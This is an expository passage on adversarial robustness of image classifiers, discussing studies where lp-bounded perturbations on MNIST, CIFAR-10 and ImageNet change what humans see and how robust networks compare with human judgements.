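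The clearest case is a classifier from another group that is proven to label 87% of MNIST test digits correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 digits altered by hand, its labels matched people's 12% of the time.

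The proof is correct, since it guarantees only that the classifier's label doesn't change within the ball. But if, at this budget, people can be led to see another class in 88% of the balls and the classifier's label is fixed in 87% of them, then at least about 75% of the balls contain an image on which people and the classifier disagree, give or take the error in a sample of 50.

### Why ordinary accuracy doesn't suffer

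A network that ignores whole strokes can still do well on ordinary MNIST digits, because they are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the test set has no digits with faint grey strokes. A network can rely on patterns that predict the label in this dataset but don't define it. For example, Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels predicts an 8 in MNIST fairly well, even after ℓ∞ changes of 0.4, although nobody would define an 8 that way.

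They call these overly robust features, the counterpart of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found. Suppose people decide the class from the sign of one number, which is either +0.5 or −0.5. A second number has nothing to do with the class in general, but in the cleaned-up dataset it is +1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second number is almost perfectly robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99. But changing the first number by just over 0.5 flips the true class without changing the classifier's prediction.

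More varied training data could break such a link. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits before attacking them, the networks agreed with people more often on the redrawn digits. Networks trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Invalid images on CIFAR-10

The usual ℓ∞ budgets for colour photographs are far smaller, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255, about three times the usual budget, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and changes of 32/255 could gradually turn one class into another. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255, four times the usual budget, can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

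Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether 8/255 is small enough. They took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their record-holding network misclassified under AutoAttack and showed the attacked versions to three people. The people chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high, and GPT-4, an AI model that accepts images, did the same. The people then classified the unaltered versions.

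An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network, for example seeing a dog in a picture that originally showed a horse. The rest no longer showed anything clearly.

Those 727 images are 7.3% of the test set. Removing them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, because the network still classifies the same 7,371 images correctly, but out of 9,273 instead of 10,000.

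This correction probably raises the network's score too much. A ball that contains an invalid picture may also contain clear pictures of a horse that the network mislabels, but the attack produces only one picture per ball. The raters also never saw the attacked images that the network got right. Some of those may be invalid too, and removing them would lower the score.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimate that people would correctly label 90.46% of all 10,000 attacked images. The estimate assumes that people agree with the network on all 7,371 images it classified correctly. On the other 2,629, the three people were right about 64% of the time. Their average accuracy was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, so they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered images. Roughly three of the 9.5 points that people lose are therefore due to images that were hard to recognise even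 before the attack, as expected at 32 by 32 pixels.

There were only three raters, all members of the research team. More importantly, the attack was designed to fool the network and misled people only as a side effect. An attack designed to mislead people within the same balls would presumably succeed more often, so 90% is not people's robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues make this point in a footnote, and have put some of the images online as a quiz so that others can add to the data.

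They connect the human figure with the plateau near 90% that their scaling law predicts. The match could easily be a coincidence, because a classifier can still get a perfect score by keeping the original label on invalid images. The certified MNIST classifier kept the original label on almost every altered digit.

Training on attacked images may even teach networks to ignore such changes. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step PGD attack used in training turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, and the network still had to learn to label it "horse".

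### Robust networks find changes that affect people

An attack on an ordinary network usually succeeds by adding a pattern that means nothing to people. Once training has removed that weakness, the attacker has to change what the picture seems to show. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this on people.

They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones, with ℓ2 training budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The pictures came from nine ImageNet categories of animals, such as dogs, frogs and crabs. People recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine categories.

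Attacks on the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. When the attack used the network trained at a budget of 3, an ℓ2 change of 30 led people to choose something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment, images were changed to look like one particular animal to the network, and people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, at the same budget, did no better than guessing. People's answers hardly depended on whether they saw the picture for 0.1 or 0.8 seconds.

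An ℓ2 change of 30 is much larger than any standard budget allows. Spread evenly over the picture, it moves each value by about 20/255, whereas a change within the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ ball has an ℓ2 length of at most 6.1. But random noise with a length of 30 doesn't normally alter what people see, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. So some pictures that people see as another class are much closer to a photograph than another photograph typically is. This experiment doesn't show that such pictures lie inside the usual balls. To be misled equally often, people needed a change about twice as large as a second network of the same kind did.

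Gaziv and colleagues describe these effects as disruptions of human perception. In ℓp research, where human judgement determines the right answer, the same pictures have changed class. The difference matters when people see a picture for only 200 milliseconds, since they might change their minds with more time. The raters in the CIFAR-10 study could take as long as they liked and still often got the class wrong.

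Both experiments suggest that ℓp scores become harder to interpret as networks improve. Nearly all successful attacks on a weak network cause real mistakes, but as the network becomes more robust, a growing share probably change the image enough that people would relabel it too.

### Where robust networks disagree

If a robust network responds to some of the same changes as people do, it may also draw the line between classes in the same place. Reznik and colleagues tested this with pictures that need not be close to any photograph. They used four networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255: the robust versions of Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L mentioned earlier, a ResNet-101 and a vision transformer called ViT-B.

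To make each picture, they assigned two networks different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They then searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture that each network would confidently label with its assigned class. The search doesn't use gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it. They kept the three best pictures for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, which gave 1,008 pictures. Ten of the 60 participants judged each picture by choosing between its two classes, with no time limit.

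Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures made with its help. One person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine people who saw the same picture 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed.

Much of this result follows from how the pictures were selected. The two networks disagree on every picture, and each person has to side with one of them, so the four scores had to average about 50%, however good the networks were. Even two networks that agreed with people on 99% of all pictures would average about 50% on those where the two networks disagreed with each other.

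An individual network could still have done well. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who shared one network's preferences, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on its own pictures, and the other networks did worse. The experiment shows that none of the four is much closer to people than the others. It also shows that disagreements are easy to find, since eight searches per combination were enough to produce 991 of the 1,008 pictures.

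The results for networks that had no part in making the pictures are more informative:

| Compared with individual people | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four networks, on their own pictures | 48.6–51.3% |
| The four networks, on pictures made with the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | 60.7–73.2% (mean 67.3%) |
| Another person | 81.3% (mean) |

The selection of pictures did not fix the scores of the 17 other networks, yet they agreed with people 14 points less often than people agreed with each other. The gap would probably be smaller on randomly chosen pictures. These pictures were selected because they split two robust networks, not because they split people, and they are likely to be hard for the other networks too, which had trained on much the same photographs with the same kind of attack.

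Robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4% across the 17 networks, but the more robust ones were not noticeably closer to people. Seventeen networks are too few to rule out a modest link. All of them were robust, so the study can't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to people than ordinary training does. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that suggests it does. When a robust network and an ordinary one disagreed about a picture, people tended to agree with the robust one.

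Both results can therefore be true. Adversarial training can stop a network from using many patterns that people don't use, but still leave the remaining boundaries in the wrong place. This would also fit Salvatore and colleagues' finding that robust networks' classes still spread through far more dimensions than real photographs do. The training objective only constrains a network near its training images, so a network could have a perfect ℓ∞ score at 4/255 and still disagree with people about most of the 1,008 pictures.
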